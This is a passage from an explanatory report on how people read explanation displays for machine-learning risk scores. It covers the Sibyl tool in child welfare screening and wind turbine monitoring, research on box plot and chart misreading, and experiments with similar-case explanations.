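One remark in Zytek's thesis is more favorable to displays of past cases. She reports that when child welfare supervisors were validating the model, explanations of its logic were less useful to them than historic trends in the data and how those trends related to the model's scores. She gives no numbers, and the trends may not have been those on the Factor Distributions page. Still, the remark fits the other comments, because a supervisor deciding whether the county should use a model needs to know how it has performed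 across many cases, which a list of one child's risk factors doesn't show.

### From children to wind turbines

The next test of Sibyl was in wind power, where nobody objects to comparing similar cases. The energy company Iberdrola wanted to predict when its turbines' brake pads would wear out early. Sending technicians up a turbine is expensive and can be dangerous, so the company's analysts need to decide which warnings to pass on to the engineers. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes five display pages planned for these analysts.

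The analysts had asked for one of the five, Similar Turbines, which was to show the past turbine readings most like the current ones and what happened afterward. The researchers also planned to work with the analysts on the distance measure, to learn which kinds of similarity were useful instead of weighting every factor equally.

Another page, Explore a Feature, had a box plot of one factor's values across the whole dataset. The plot marked the median, which the description of the child welfare version doesn't mention. An analyst could use the plot to see whether a brake temperature was unusual for a turbine, but not whether it was unusual for a turbine with the same predicted risk. The plan therefore separated the outcomes and distributions that Factor Distributions had combined. It showed outcomes next to individual similar cases and distributions for the whole dataset, and no page gave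 the outcome rate for a score.

The study in Zytek's 2025 thesis no longer tested the Similar Turbines page. Two analysts spent 40 minutes using six other pages to review data on 20 turbines as they would at work, and said what they would report. The model predicted failure throughout the period for one turbine, from some point onward for two, only at first for nine, and never for eight.

Neither analyst would have sent an urgent alert based on the tool alone. One would not have shared any of its explanations until people trusted the system more. The other would have listed the turbines with predicted failures and the components involved, and compared those turbines' readings with those of other turbines at the same wind farm. This comparison is close to a factor distribution, because it compares the factor values of cases with one prediction with those of the rest. The analyst would have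 had to make it without a page designed for it.

The same analyst wanted a measure of how uncertain each prediction was and an explanation of that uncertainty. Zytek had already listed uncertainty among the things such a system should offer, but the pages in the study didn't include it. The analysts did see the model's probability of failure, but that doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is, because a probability of 70 percent can rest on thousands of similar readings or on a handful. A count of past turbines with the same prediction, and of how many then failed, would have met part of this request, but only roughly, because only about one brake pad fails each month across all the turbines.

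Both analysts rated the summary of predictions, the page on factor contributions and the page on the model as a whole "extremely useful". The page on the model included the ranking of factors by importance, which nobody in the child welfare studies had found helpful. The analysts know more about data than the screeners, have days instead of minutes, and look for trends across many turbines as part of their job. Their ratings are weak evidence because there were only two of them and they had been working with the researchers for years. But the ratings fit the screeners' view that general information about a model belongs outside the meeting.

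The software also recorded what the analysts did, which the child welfare studies had not reported. On average, the analysts rated a page that shows how predictions change over time as better than "very useful", but they spent much less time on the time-comparison pages than Zytek had expected. People can like a page without using it much, so a record of who opened the Factor Distributions page, and for how long, might change how we interpret its 20.5 percent.

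Zytek and her co-authors concluded from the child welfare project that formal user studies are a weak way to measure practical benefit. In 2023 they planned to put the turbine tool into daily use for one to three months and compare the results with earlier periods under similar conditions. With one failure a month, counting failures would take too long, so they favored measuring the share of alerts that engineers think are worth investigating further. The thesis still describes this evaluation as a future step.

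### What became of the page for a single score

The specification for the general version of Sibyl still includes the idea behind Factor Distributions. In Chapter 6 of the thesis, Zytek lists what users should be able to do with such a system, including seeing the model's past predictions and their outcomes. The API has a route for this, which a developer could use to build a same-score page. But Zytek's table of the pages that users see doesn't assign this item to any of them.

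The screenshots in Appendix C, which use house prices as an example, include three pages that come close. One shows how much each factor raised or lowered the predictions within a price range the user chooses. This groups cases by prediction, as Factor Distributions did, but it shows the factors' contributions instead of their values, and it doesn't show outcomes. Another page plots every house in the training data as a dot, whose position gives the factor's value and contribution and whose color gives the predicted price. A patient reader could pick out the dots of one color and roughly estimate how the factor's values are distributed at that predicted price, but the page doesn't show what the houses sold for. The third compares a house's factor values with those of its two nearest neighbors.

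Zytek doesn't explain why the new system lacks the original page. The page's ratings can't be the whole reason, because the new system has versions of the Sandbox, which did worse among the screeners, and Factor Importance, which got no votes.

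## How accurately people read bars, box plots and percentages

The screeners' ratings of Sibyl don't show whether they read its charts correctly. A screener could have misread the box plots in Factor Distributions and still ticked it as helpful. Researchers in education and data visualization have measured how often people misread charts like these. None of their experiments tested Sibyl's page, and the participants were students, online workers and statisticians, not screeners. But several of the mistakes they found would be easy to make on Sibyl's page, especially with the box plots it uses for numeric factors.

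### Mistaking a longer box for more children

Each part of a box plot covers a fixed share of the cases, however long it is. In the example of 200 children with a score of 17, the plot for age has these parts:

| Part of the plot | Ages | Length | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left whisker | 0 to 2 | 2 years | about 50 |
| Box | 2 to 9 | 7 years | about 100 |
| Right whisker | 9 to 17 | 8 years | about 50 |

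The right whisker is four times as long as the left one because the oldest quarter of the children are more spread out in age, not because there are more of them. In most other charts, including the progress bars and segmented bars on the same Sibyl page, a bigger shape means more cases. Someone who read the box plot the same way would conclude that far more of these children are over 9 than under 2.

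Students often take a larger area in a box plot to mean more people. *Experts' Misinterpretation of Box Plots* (Lem, Onghena and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment the same researchers published in 2013. Students saw pairs of box plots of exam results and had to decide which group had more students with marks above 10 out of 20, or whether the numbers were equal. The correct answer usually depended on the median. Suppose one group's box runs from 6 to 12 with a median of 11, and the other's runs from 8 to 16 with a median of 9. More than half of the first group scored above 10 and less than half of the second did, but the second box has much more of its area above 10. Students were correct 90.4 percent of the time when comparing areas gave the right answer, but only 63.0 percent of the time when it gave a wrong one.

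The students had scored almost perfectly on a test of what the parts of a box plot mean, so not knowing the chart's rules can't explain the gap. *Understanding student errors in comparing data sets with boxplots* (Abt, Loibl and colleagues, 2025) reports the same error in 100 university students and in 297 people who had finished at least secondary school.

Experts do much better, but a misleading area still affects them. Lem's team gave the same test to 35 people who regularly used box plots, including nine statistics professors. They answered wrongly 2.2 percent of the time when the area pointed to the correct answer and 4.8 percent when it didn't. Their correct answers also took longer when the area was misleading, at 4.2 seconds instead of 3.7. The researchers suggest that experts could make more mistakes when they are hurried or distracted. A screening team is usually hurried, and most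 of its members probably have less practice with box plots than a statistics professor.

Some students make a different mistake and assume that the whiskers contain no cases. On the age plot, they would overlook half of the children, including all 30 infants. The plot for earlier referrals has no left whisker, because the 70 children with no earlier referrals put the first quartile at 0. More than a third of the group therefore takes up no length on the chart. The right whisker, from 5 referrals to 14, is almost twice as long as the box but covers no more than a quarter of the children. A bar chart with bars for 0, 1, 2 and more referrals would show this factor better.

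### Warnings, shading and explanations

Adding a general warning to a box plot probably won't help. In the 2013 experiment, the researchers warned one group of students that graphs can be misleading and urged them to avoid mistakes. These students took longer to answer but made the error just as often. Students also relied more on the area of the box when it was dark gray than when it matched the background. Drawing Sibyl's boxes as outlines would therefore be an easy improvement, though it wouldn't eliminate the error.

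An explanation works better when it names the misreading and corrects it. In *Teaching Box Plots*, Lem, Kempen and colleagues gave 188 first-year students one of four texts to study at home, then asked three multiple-choice questions that students would get wrong if they made the area misreading. Students given a standard textbook explanation answered 54.8 percent correctly. Students whose text stated the misreading, said it was incorrect and explained the right reading answered 73.2 percent correctly. A third group saw box plots laid over histograms, which use bars to show how many cases fall into each range of values. They scored 67.4 percent, but their improvement over the textbook group could have been due to chance. Students given both the correction and the histograms scored 73.5 percent, hardly more than those given the correction alone.

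A caption on Sibyl's page could say, "The box always covers the middle half of the children, so a longer box does not mean more children." A caption this short would probably help less than the study's longer text and exercises. The full explanation would fit more easily into training, where the screeners had already suggested using the page. Even after training, more than a quarter of the answers might still be wrong, and the researchers did not test how long the benefit lasted.

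### What a median line would add

All of these experiments used box plots with a marked median. Sibyl's plot may not mark the median, and without that mark even a careful expert could not do the exam task.

But a median line could also attract too much attention. In *How can eye-tracking data be used to understand cognitive processes*, Abt, Leuders and colleagues discuss people who compare medians even when the answer depends on another part of the plot. Suppose a screener wants to know whether children aged 4 or older are more common at a score of 17 or a score of 12. The median age is 7 at a score of 17 and 6 at a score of 12, which shows only that at least half of each group is 4 or older. The screener needs the first quartiles to tell the groups apart. At a score of 12 the first quartile is 5, so at least 75 percent of the children are 4 or older. At a score of 17 it is 2, and the earlier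 table of ages puts the share at 60 percent.

Abt's team recorded the eye movements of 14 people as they answered questions of this kind. Their strategies differed mainly in which quartile they looked at. The study was small, but it fits the team's earlier finding that people tend to get all the questions of one type right or all of them wrong. Someone who uses the wrong part of the plot will probably do so on every chart, and seeing more charts may not correct the habit.

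Printing the values in a sentence would avoid much of the difficulty of reading a box plot. For example, the page could say that a quarter of the children are 2 or younger, half are 7 or younger, and a quarter are 9 or older. This sentence contains the same information as the box and median line, and it makes sense when someone reads it aloud in a meeting. *Teaching Box Plots* cites earlier work in which students had more trouble with box plots than with plain summary statistics.

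### Dots, histograms and comparisons between groups

A more radical change would be to draw a dot for every child. The dots would show the 70 children with no earlier referrals as a tall stack at zero, and reveal gaps and clusters that a box hides. People would presumably also make better judgments if they could see every case.

Newburger and Elmqvist (2023) expected this too in *Comparing Overlapping Data Distributions Using Visualization*, but they found the opposite. They showed pairs of samples to 212 online workers and asked whether the two seemed to come from the same source or different ones. Each worker saw one type of chart and judged 30 pairs, usually in less than ten seconds each. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with a t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ by more than chance would easily explain. About half of the pairs differed by this test, so guessing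 would be right about half the time.

Workers who saw box plots were right about 70 percent of the time. Those who saw smooth bell curves fitted to the data did slightly better. Workers did worse with dot plots and histograms, and were hardly better than guessing when histograms were placed one above the other. Accuracy with strip plots, which draw a short line for every case, fell in between. Accuracy with dot and strip plots was lower for larger samples, probably because the marks overlapped. Training in statistics made little difference. Workers with little or no experience were right 60.2 percent of the time, and those with moderate experience 63.6 percent.

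This is good evidence against assuming that dots are always clearer, but it doesn't show that they are the wrong choice for Sibyl. The main advantage of dots is that they can reveal an unusual shape. The experiment couldn't test this because all the samples came from bell-shaped distributions, which a box plot or a fitted curve summarizes well. Counts of earlier referrals aren't bell-shaped, and a bell curve fitted to them would extend to negative numbers. Participants also had to compare two groups, while someone reading Sibyl's page is mostly trying to find out what one group is like.

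The workers' box plots also had different whiskers from Sibyl's, ending at the 10th and 90th percentiles. Sibyl's whiskers extend to the lowest and highest values, so the 70 percent result may not apply to its plots, especially if they don't show the median. The shorter whiskers would be worth copying because one child with an extreme value couldn't stretch them.

For a group of nine children, dots are probably better than a box plot, because they would hardly overlap and a quartile of nine values depends on only one or two children. For 200 children, a box plot seems reasonable for age, with dots available to anyone who wants to check the shape of the distribution.

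All the charts in this line of research have problems. In *Fitting Bell Curves to Data Distributions using Visualization* (2023), people overestimated the spread of values with several types of chart but underestimated it with box plots. A screener who underestimated the spread in this way would think the children with a score of 17 were closer in age than they are. People also misread histograms by looking for the measured values on the vertical axis, which shows the number of cases. According to Utrecht University's *New teaching materials improve statistical numeracy*, 50 to 60 percent of the students tested used a wrong strategy of this kind.

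The best chart may also depend on the task. Lem, Onghena and colleagues (2013), in *External Representations for Data Distributions*, gave university students different charts for the same set of tasks. Some charts worked better for some tasks, but accuracy was so low overall that the researchers made no strong claims about which chart to use for which task.

### Adding all children for comparison

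The most useful addition to the box plot may be a second one, on the same scale, for all referred children. Newburger and Elmqvist's results suggest that people can compare box plots in this way, at least when the difference is large. When the difference was near the threshold of statistical significance, the workers in their study did little better than chance. They also tended to require too large a difference before deciding that two samples came from different sources.

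Whether a difference could be due to chance depends on the number of cases, which a box plot doesn't show. Suppose the averages of two samples differ by 0.2 and each sample has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.7, which is typical of the experiment. The t-test divides the difference by its standard error, here 0.7 × √(2/n), where n is the size of each sample. The difference counts as significant if the result is above about 2.

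| Cases in each sample | Standard error | Test result | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.165 | 1.2 | No |
| 144 | 0.082 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 6.4 | Yes |

The boxes could look almost the same in all three rows. Newburger and Elmqvist told the workers the sample size before each set of trials. A designer who adds a comparison with all children should likewise show the number of children in each group beside it. The software could also do the test and add a short note, such as "younger than average", so nobody has to judge by eye.

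### Segments that start in different places

Comparisons are harder with Sibyl's segmented bars. In the 1984 paper *Graphical perception*, the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked by accuracy the basic visual judgments that people make when they read graphs. They recommended that designers use judgments as high in the ranking as possible. Judging positions along a common scale ranks above judging lengths. A reader only has to compare where two bars end if they start from the same line, but has to compare their lengths if they start in different places.

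In a segmented bar, only the segments at the two ends have a fixed edge. Suppose a second bar for all referred children appears below the one for a score of 17:

| Age | Score of 17 | Position on bar | All referred children | Position on bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 15% | 0 to 15 | 5% | 0 to 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 to 40 | 18% | 5 to 23 |
| 4 to 9 | 35% | 40 to 75 | 35% | 23 to 58 |
| 10 to 17 | 25% | 75 to 100 | 42% | 58 to 100 |

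Readers can easily see that infants are three times as common at a score of 17, because both infant segments start at the left edge. The two segments for ages 4 to 9 are the same length, but one starts 17 points further to the right. A hurried reader could mistake this shift for a difference in how common the age group is.

Drawing a separate pair of bars for each age group, all starting from the same line, would remove the problem. The chart would then take four rows instead of one or two, and readers would no longer see at a glance that the shares add up to 100 percent. This seems worthwhile when the chart is meant to compare two groups. If the page shows only one group, the segmented bar is probably good enough, as long as the percentages are always visible on the segments, so that readers can compare the numbers instead of the lengths. For categories without a natural order, such as types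 of allegation, the designer can put the most important one at the left edge and keep the order the same for every score.

The progress bars that Sibyl uses for binary factors do well in Cleveland and McGill's ranking. If the bars share a left edge and a scale, a reader can easily compare the share of children with an earlier referral to the share with an active court case. A mark on each bar for the factor's share among all children would also work, because the reader would compare two positions on the same bar.

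### Percentages, counts and rows of figures

A progress bar doesn't show the size of the group, so it needs a label such as "65% (130 of 200 children)". Printing both the percentage and the counts is better than printing only the counts, because most people can't quickly tell whether 44 removals among 200 children is a higher rate than 13 among 60.

Counts can also help people who read a factor chart backward, a mistake psychologists call confusion of the inverse. People generally find it easier to work out the reversed share from natural frequencies, meaning counts of cases in a single population, than from percentages, which require Bayes' rule. A chart that changes "65%" to "130 of 200" would also need a second line, "Of all 2,400 children with an earlier referral, 130 scored 17," so that readers could see both shares without calculating anything.

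The label "Earlier referral: 65%" leaves readers to guess which group the percentage is a share of. "Of the 200 children who scored 17, 130 had an earlier referral" is longer, but it names the group first, which makes it less natural to misread the figure as the share of children with an earlier referral who scored 17.

A designer could show the outcome rate with an icon array, a grid of small figures with some colored in. For a removal rate of 22 percent, 22 of 100 figures would be colored. Readers expect a larger colored area to mean more children, which is true of an icon array but not of a box plot. An icon array also shows the 78 children who were not removed, whom a reader might forget when the page gives only a removal percentage.

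An array of 100 figures would hide the size of the group, since 2 removals among 9 children and 22 among 100 would both appear as 22 colored figures. A grid with one figure per child would avoid this for small groups. Low scores need larger grids because the removal rate can be very small. In the Colorado trial county, a score of 1 meant a less than 0.5 percent chance of removal, which is less than half a figure in a grid of 100 but up to 5 figures in a grid of 1,000. Using icon arrays for ten factors as well would put more than 1,000 figures on the page, so it makes sense to use them only for the removal rate and keep bars for the binary factors.

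## Experiments that show people similar past cases

Someone can read a chart correctly and still not know when to trust a score. The experiments that come closest to testing whether people know when to trust a score used similar-case displays, which show individual past cases. Colorado's screeners objected to Sibyl's version of such a page, but most people can understand a past case without training, which is an advantage over box plots. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for designers, includes similar examples among twelve kinds of explanation that require no technical knowledge.

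### How software finds similar cases

The builder chooses a distance, a formula that turns the differences between two cases into one number. The most common formula, Euclidean distance, squares the difference on each factor, adds up the squares and takes the square root of the sum. The software calculates the distance from the current case to every past case and retrieves the *k* cases with the smallest distances, called the *k* nearest neighbors. The display shows those cases and their outcomes.

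Suppose the current child is 6 years old and has one earlier referral, and the records contain only the six children below. If one referral counts as much as one year of age, the distance to child C is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8. The last three columns give the distances when one referral counts as much as one, two or three years of age.

| Past case | Age | Earlier referrals | Removed? | One year | Two years | Three years |
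|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | Yes | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| B | 5 | 4 | Yes | 3.2 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| C | 8 | 3 | Yes | 2.8 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| D | 10 | 1 | No | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| E | 2 | 2 | No | 4.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| F | 11 | 1 | No | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With the first weighting, the three nearest neighbors are A, B and C, and the agency removed all of them. With the second, they are C, D and E, and the agency removed only C. With the third, they are D, E and F, and the agency removed none. The apparent removal rate drops from 100 percent to 33 percent to zero, although the child and the records stay the same.

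None of these weightings is obviously correct. In the invented model described earlier, age makes no difference after a child's first birthday, which is a reason to give referrals more weight. But a screener who wants to know whether a child is old enough to ask for help might want age to count more. Recording age in months instead of years would also give it more weight, because each difference in age would be 12 times as large, and the software would then mostly match children by age.

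Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, adds that the right weight for one factor can depend on another. For example, a change of school is relevant for a teenager but not for an infant. A formula that allowed for this would find better matches, but it would be harder to explain to screeners, who may reject a past case if they can't tell why it was chosen.

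The builder also has to choose *k*, the number of neighbors. One removal among three neighbors is a rate of 33 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval from 6 to 79 percent. Eleven removals among 50 neighbors is a rate of 22 percent, with an interval from 13 to 35 percent. But the most distant of the 50 neighbors may not resemble the child much. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), Poché, Hervier and Bakkay warn that where records are sparse, even the nearest cases may be too different to be relevant.

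### Similar in the records or similar to the model

A distance calculated from the recorded factors can show what happened to children with similar records, but it doesn't use the model, so it can't show which children the model treats as similar. Poché and colleagues describe several ways to use the model to measure similarity. The software can weight each factor by its importance to the model, or compare how much each factor contributed to the predictions for two cases. If the model is a neural network, the software can also compare the numbers the network produces internally. A neural network processes a case in several steps, called layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. The network makes its prediction from the last list, which summarizes the case, so it treats two cases with similar last lists as similar even if their original records differ.

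A logistic regression has no such layers, but its designers must also choose what the software compares. The infant and the thirteen-year-old in the earlier example share no risk factors but have the same total, −1.8. A second infant differs from the first only in that her mother was never in foster care, so her total is −2.5. The second infant is closer to the first if the software compares risk factors, but the thirteen-year-old is closer if it compares totals.

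| What the software compares | Distance to the thirteen-year-old | Distance to the second infant |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded factors | 14.0 | 1.0 |
| Each factor's contribution | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| The model's total | 0 | 0.7 |

When the software compares totals, the thirteen-year-old becomes the infant's nearest neighbor. A similar-case display that does this would retrieve children with the same score, as Sibyl's Factor Distributions page does. The two displays are therefore the ends of a range, and a distance based on a model's internal values falls somewhere between them.

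In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) propose two tests of whether an explanation accurately reflects a model. The first, consistency, requires that cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. If a display shows the single nearest neighbor, all the children for whom it shows child D should have the same prediction. The second, sufficiency, requires that all cases to which an explanation applies get the same prediction, even those for which the display gave a different explanation.

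Sufficiency is hard to check, because nobody can confirm that D is the nearest child without seeing all the other records. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest a fixed maximum distance as an alternative. A child welfare page could show only children whose age is within two years of the current child's and whose number of earlier referrals is within one. A screener could see at a glance whether each child shown meets these limits. None of the six children in the first table would qualify, so the page would be blank, which seems more honest than showing the nearest three.

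### Fifty similar heartbeats

In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), Suresh and colleagues built a similar-case display for a neural network that classifies heartbeats as normal or as one of three abnormal kinds. The network's input is a single beat from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity as a wave. The network was trained on 81,123 labeled beats. It classified 98.3 percent of the test beats correctly, but only about 70 percent of each of the two rarest kinds.

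For each new beat, the software retrieved the 50 training beats nearest to it in the network's last internal layer, a list of 32 numbers. A histogram showed how many of the 50 had each label. A row of 50 dots, colored by label, showed the beats in order from most to least similar. Users could select any stretch of the row to see the waves of those beats overlaid.

This gives the user several clues about how reliable a prediction is. If 45 of the 50 neighbors are normal, a prediction of "normal" seems safer than if only 25 are. If ten neighbors are abnormal, it matters whether they come first in the row or last. If the overlaid waves look like a single line, the network was probably trained on many beats like this one, while a tangle suggests that it wasn't.

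Three fourth-year medical students and 11 physicians tried the display over video and described their thinking aloud. They also used a comparison display, which gave the predicted label and its probability and highlighted the parts of the wave that mattered most to the prediction. In a third condition, participants could also edit the beat, for example by stretching it, and see how its neighbors changed. A main aim of the study was to see how participants responded to wrong predictions, so the researchers chose beats for which 4 of the 12 predictions in each condition were wrong.

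| Prediction | Agreed, with highlights | Agreed, with neighbors | Agreed, with neighbors and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When participants saw the highlights, they accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. Seven of the 14 talked themselves out of a correct first impression. One began to call a beat abnormal, saw that the network had classified it as normal, and then found features of the wave that seemed to support that classification.

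Eight participants used the neighbors to work out what made the network's prediction uncertain, then used their own knowledge to resolve it. In one case, the network predicted "normal" because most of the neighbors were normal. A participant noticed that the normal neighbors had a small bump called a P-wave, while the current beat and its abnormal neighbors did not, and correctly classified the beat as abnormal. Someone who had looked only at the histogram would probably have made the same mistake as the network.

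The drop from 73 to 48 percent is large, but it comes from 14 people who saw four wrong predictions with each display. It also measures how often they agreed with those predictions, not how often they made the correct diagnosis. Participants who didn't agree with a wrong prediction often wanted more information about the patient before deciding. This is sensible in a hospital, where a doctor can order another test. A screening team has less time to wait, and getting more information often means starting the investigation it is deciding whether to start.

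Suresh and colleagues also found a weakness with rare kinds of beat. One abnormal kind made up only 2.7 percent of the training data, so the network had trouble recognizing it and there weren't enough similar beats to fill the list. Participants saw neighbors that looked nothing like the current beat, and didn't realize that the data might contain too few examples until the researchers explained it. Removal was about as rare in the Colorado trial, at roughly 2 percent of children, so a similar-case page for screeners would need to show how many comparable removals its records contain.

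Some beats that looked almost identical had different labels because the specialists who labeled them had also seen the beats before and after, which the network and the participants had not. Child welfare records can have the same problem when an investigator learned something decisive at the family's home that never became a factor in the data. Two children may then look alike in the data but have had different outcomes for a good reason.

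### Predicting an image classifier's mistakes

The doctors could dismiss a misleading neighbor because they knew what a heartbeat should look like. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) gave 149 online workers a task that needed much less expertise. For each of 60 images, the workers said whether it was about baseball, predicted whether a classifier (a model that assigns labels) would label it as baseball, and then learned the classifier's answer. Many of the images that weren't about baseball showed other sports, which made the classifier's mistakes more plausible.

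All the workers saw the first 20 images without neighbors. For the remaining 40, one group also saw each image's four nearest neighbors, meaning the four closest images on a two-dimensional map. The researchers made this map by compressing the 4,096 numbers that the classifier used to represent each image.

In the last block of 20 images, workers who saw neighbors correctly predicted the classifier's answer 14.3 times on average, compared with 12.8 for workers who didn't, a difference too large to be due to chance. However, the researchers had picked the images so that the classifier was right on 14 of every 20. A worker who recognized every image and always expected the classifier to be right would have scored 14 without seeing any neighbors. The neighbors seem to have helped mostly by stopping people from expecting the classifier to fail on images it got right.

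People also appear to have treated the neighbors as votes. The neighbors helped more when more of the four belonged to the class that the classifier chose. When few belonged to it, workers who saw neighbors tended to do worse than workers who didn't.

Seeing the neighbors also made workers less accurate at recognizing the images themselves. In the first block, before they saw neighbors, these workers recognized 98.9 percent of the images correctly. In the next two blocks, with neighbors, they recognized 92.4 and 93.4 percent, while the other group stayed at about 98 percent throughout. On one image, 56 percent of the workers with neighbors were right, compared with 99 percent of those without. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that seeing an image among its neighbors may change how people perceive it. Some workers may instead have confused the question about the image with the question about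 the classifier, since they answered both for each image.

The researchers deliberately chose many images whose neighbors belonged to the other class, so the effect would probably be smaller with ordinary images. But recognizing baseball is easy, and people are unlikely to be more resistant to the effect when judging whether a family is dangerous. In screening, a team's own view of the allegation is its main check on the score. If seeing similar past cases pulls that view toward the score, the team may not notice a disagreement that should have made it look again.

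### Similar cases or lists of factors

Several experiments have compared similar cases with explanations that list factors, like Sibyl's Case-Specific Details page. The one closest to child welfare asked people whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, gave this task to 782 people, and asked another 561 to predict the main type of tree in an area of forest. Each person worked through 32 cases, making a prediction, seeing the model's prediction and then making a final one. Some saw no explanation. Others saw one of four kinds:

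- how important each factor is to the model overall
- how much each factor contributed to the current prediction
- nearest neighbors
- counterfactuals, which show how a case would have to differ for the model to change its prediction

Wang and Yin wanted an explanation to improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognize when it was uncertain, and help them trust it to the right degree. The results differed greatly between the reoffending task and the forest task. In a pilot study, 83 percent of participants had said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a later journal article on this research, reports three randomized experiments. Many of the explanations met none of the aims when people knew little about the task, but when people knew more, factor contributions met the most aims.

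The similar cases may have done poorly because of how the researchers selected them. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), the display used only past cases that the model had predicted correctly, and it always included one from each predicted class. Every defendant therefore appeared beside one person who had reoffended and one who had not. The outcomes shown were the same for high-risk and low-risk defendants, and the display could never reveal a mistake by the model.

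Chen and colleagues had 13 people use census data to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and another 13 guess people's professions from short biographies. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with a model's predictions. Half of the cases came with a factor explanation, and half came with the two most similar cases. For each similar case, the display gave the model's prediction and the true answer, so people could see whether the model had been wrong. The model was wrong on 6 of the 16 cases that people judged.

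On their own, participants were right about 61 percent of the time on income and 60 percent on professions. With factor explanations, they were right 61 and 64 percent of the time, and with neighbors, 71 percent on both tasks. The model alone was right 62.5 percent of the time, so participants who saw neighbors did better than either the model or participants alone. Researchers call this complementary performance, and *In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023 review, argues that explanations seldom produce it.

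Participants' accuracy differed between the two explanations only when the model was wrong. When the model was right, participants were right in 114 of 130 judgments with either explanation. When it was wrong, they were right in 34 of 78 judgments with neighbors, but only 16 of 78 with factors. Participants had also judged about 44 percent of these difficult cases correctly on their own, the same share as with neighbors. Neighbors therefore let people benefit from the model's correct predictions without making them less accurate when it was wrong.

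The factor explanations helped less with this because participants tended to defer to the model when they couldn't judge whether its weights made sense. They could have taken it as a warning when the factors for and against a prediction were nearly balanced, but few noticed. A past case that the model had plainly got wrong was much easier to spot.

### When the neighbors look reassuring

Chen and colleagues counted how often the model had been wrong about the neighbors themselves. Combining their two tasks gives the following totals.

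| The model's record on the two neighbors | Judgments | Model right on the current case | Participants right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 126 | 93 | 9 of 33 |
| Right on one | 59 | 37 | 5 of 22 |
| Wrong on both | 23 | 0 | 20 of 23 |

When the model had been wrong about both neighbors, it was also wrong about the current case every time, and participants nearly always overrode it. This is the best evidence that similar cases can warn people about an unreliable prediction. The 100% error rate is partly luck, because there were only 23 such judgments and several participants may have seen the same case.

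However, in 33 of the 78 judgments in which the model was wrong, it had been right about both neighbors. Participants caught only 9 of those mistakes. The software selects neighbors using the same records as the model, so both can leave out the same important facts. Suppose a caller reports that a violent former partner has moved back into a child's home, but the agency's data has no factor for this. The model gives the child a low score. The software finds 50 children with similar records and few removals, most of whom had no such person at home. Their outcomes make the score look well supported, though neither the score nor the selection of neighbors accounts for the new danger.

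Model errors were also much more common in the experiment than they would normally be. The models were right on 62.5 percent of the cases shown, but on new cases the income model is right about 81 percent of the time and the profession model about 75 percent. If participants had responded to right and wrong predictions in the same way at these normal rates, those shown neighbors would have been right about 81 percent of the time on income and 76 percent on professions. Those shown factor explanations would have been right about 73 percent of the time on both tasks. Participants would still have done better with neighbors than with factors, but no longer noticeably better than the model alone.

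Eleven of the 26 participants preferred the factor explanations, even though 7 of those 11 had done better with neighbors. They found factors quicker to take in, which may also explain why Sibyl's screeners favored Case-Specific Details.

Other experiments do not settle the comparison. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, participants used a model's predictions to make decisions about mushrooms. Explanations showed them highlighted image areas, nearest neighbors or the visual concepts the model had detected. Neighbors improved decisions the most overall, but their effect varied from one mushroom to another. The explanations seemed to work particularly well when they gave people a reason to doubt a specific prediction. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and colleagues (2021) found that a model's predictions tended to make people more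 accurate, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation helped further.

Similar cases seem to help when they can expose errors and the user knows enough to judge how similar they really are. That would explain why they worked well with the doctors and badly when the display showed only the model's successes. This explanation is tentative, because the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and models.

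### From similar cases to same-score groups

The warning in Chen's study depends on predictions that are clearly right or wrong, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. A risk score of 15 can't be judged that way, because in the Colorado trial it meant only a 14 percent chance of removal. A screener who sees one similar past case that ended in removal therefore can't use it to catch an error as Chen's participants did.

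Mixed outcomes also mean something different among cases with the same score than among similar cases. A group of similar heartbeats with several labels suggests that the network can't tell them apart, and Hüllermeier treats mixed neighbors as a sign that a prediction is uncertain. Among cases with the same score, mixed outcomes are expected even if the model is well calibrated. A removal rate near 50 percent makes the outcome for one child harder to predict than a rate near zero does, but it doesn't make the score less reliable.

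A few neighbors are especially misleading when the event is uncommon. Suppose that a child and her two nearest neighbors each had a 14 percent chance of removal. The chance that the agency removed neither neighbor is 0.86 × 0.86, or 74 percent, so the page would usually show two children who stayed at home. A team could easily conclude that the score is too high. About one time in 50, the agency would have removed both, and the same score would look far too low. A rate based on 200 children avoids these swings, which is the strongest reason to prefer a same-score summary to a few cases.

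None of these experiments put a group rate and a few individual histories on the same screen, so they can't show which one people would follow. Glasgow's results suggest that even four images can sway a judgment that people would otherwise make correctly. One of Chen's participants said they trusted the neighbors' true answers more than the model's predictions. Detailed histories of real families would probably persuade people more than pictures of baseball games, but this is a guess, and experienced screeners might discount the histories.

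Doctors could compare the shapes of two waves directly, but children with the same score may share no pattern that a screener could recognize, so the number removed from their homes is the only direct evidence about the outcome. That number also depends on which children the agency investigated, a problem that the true labels of baseball images don't have.

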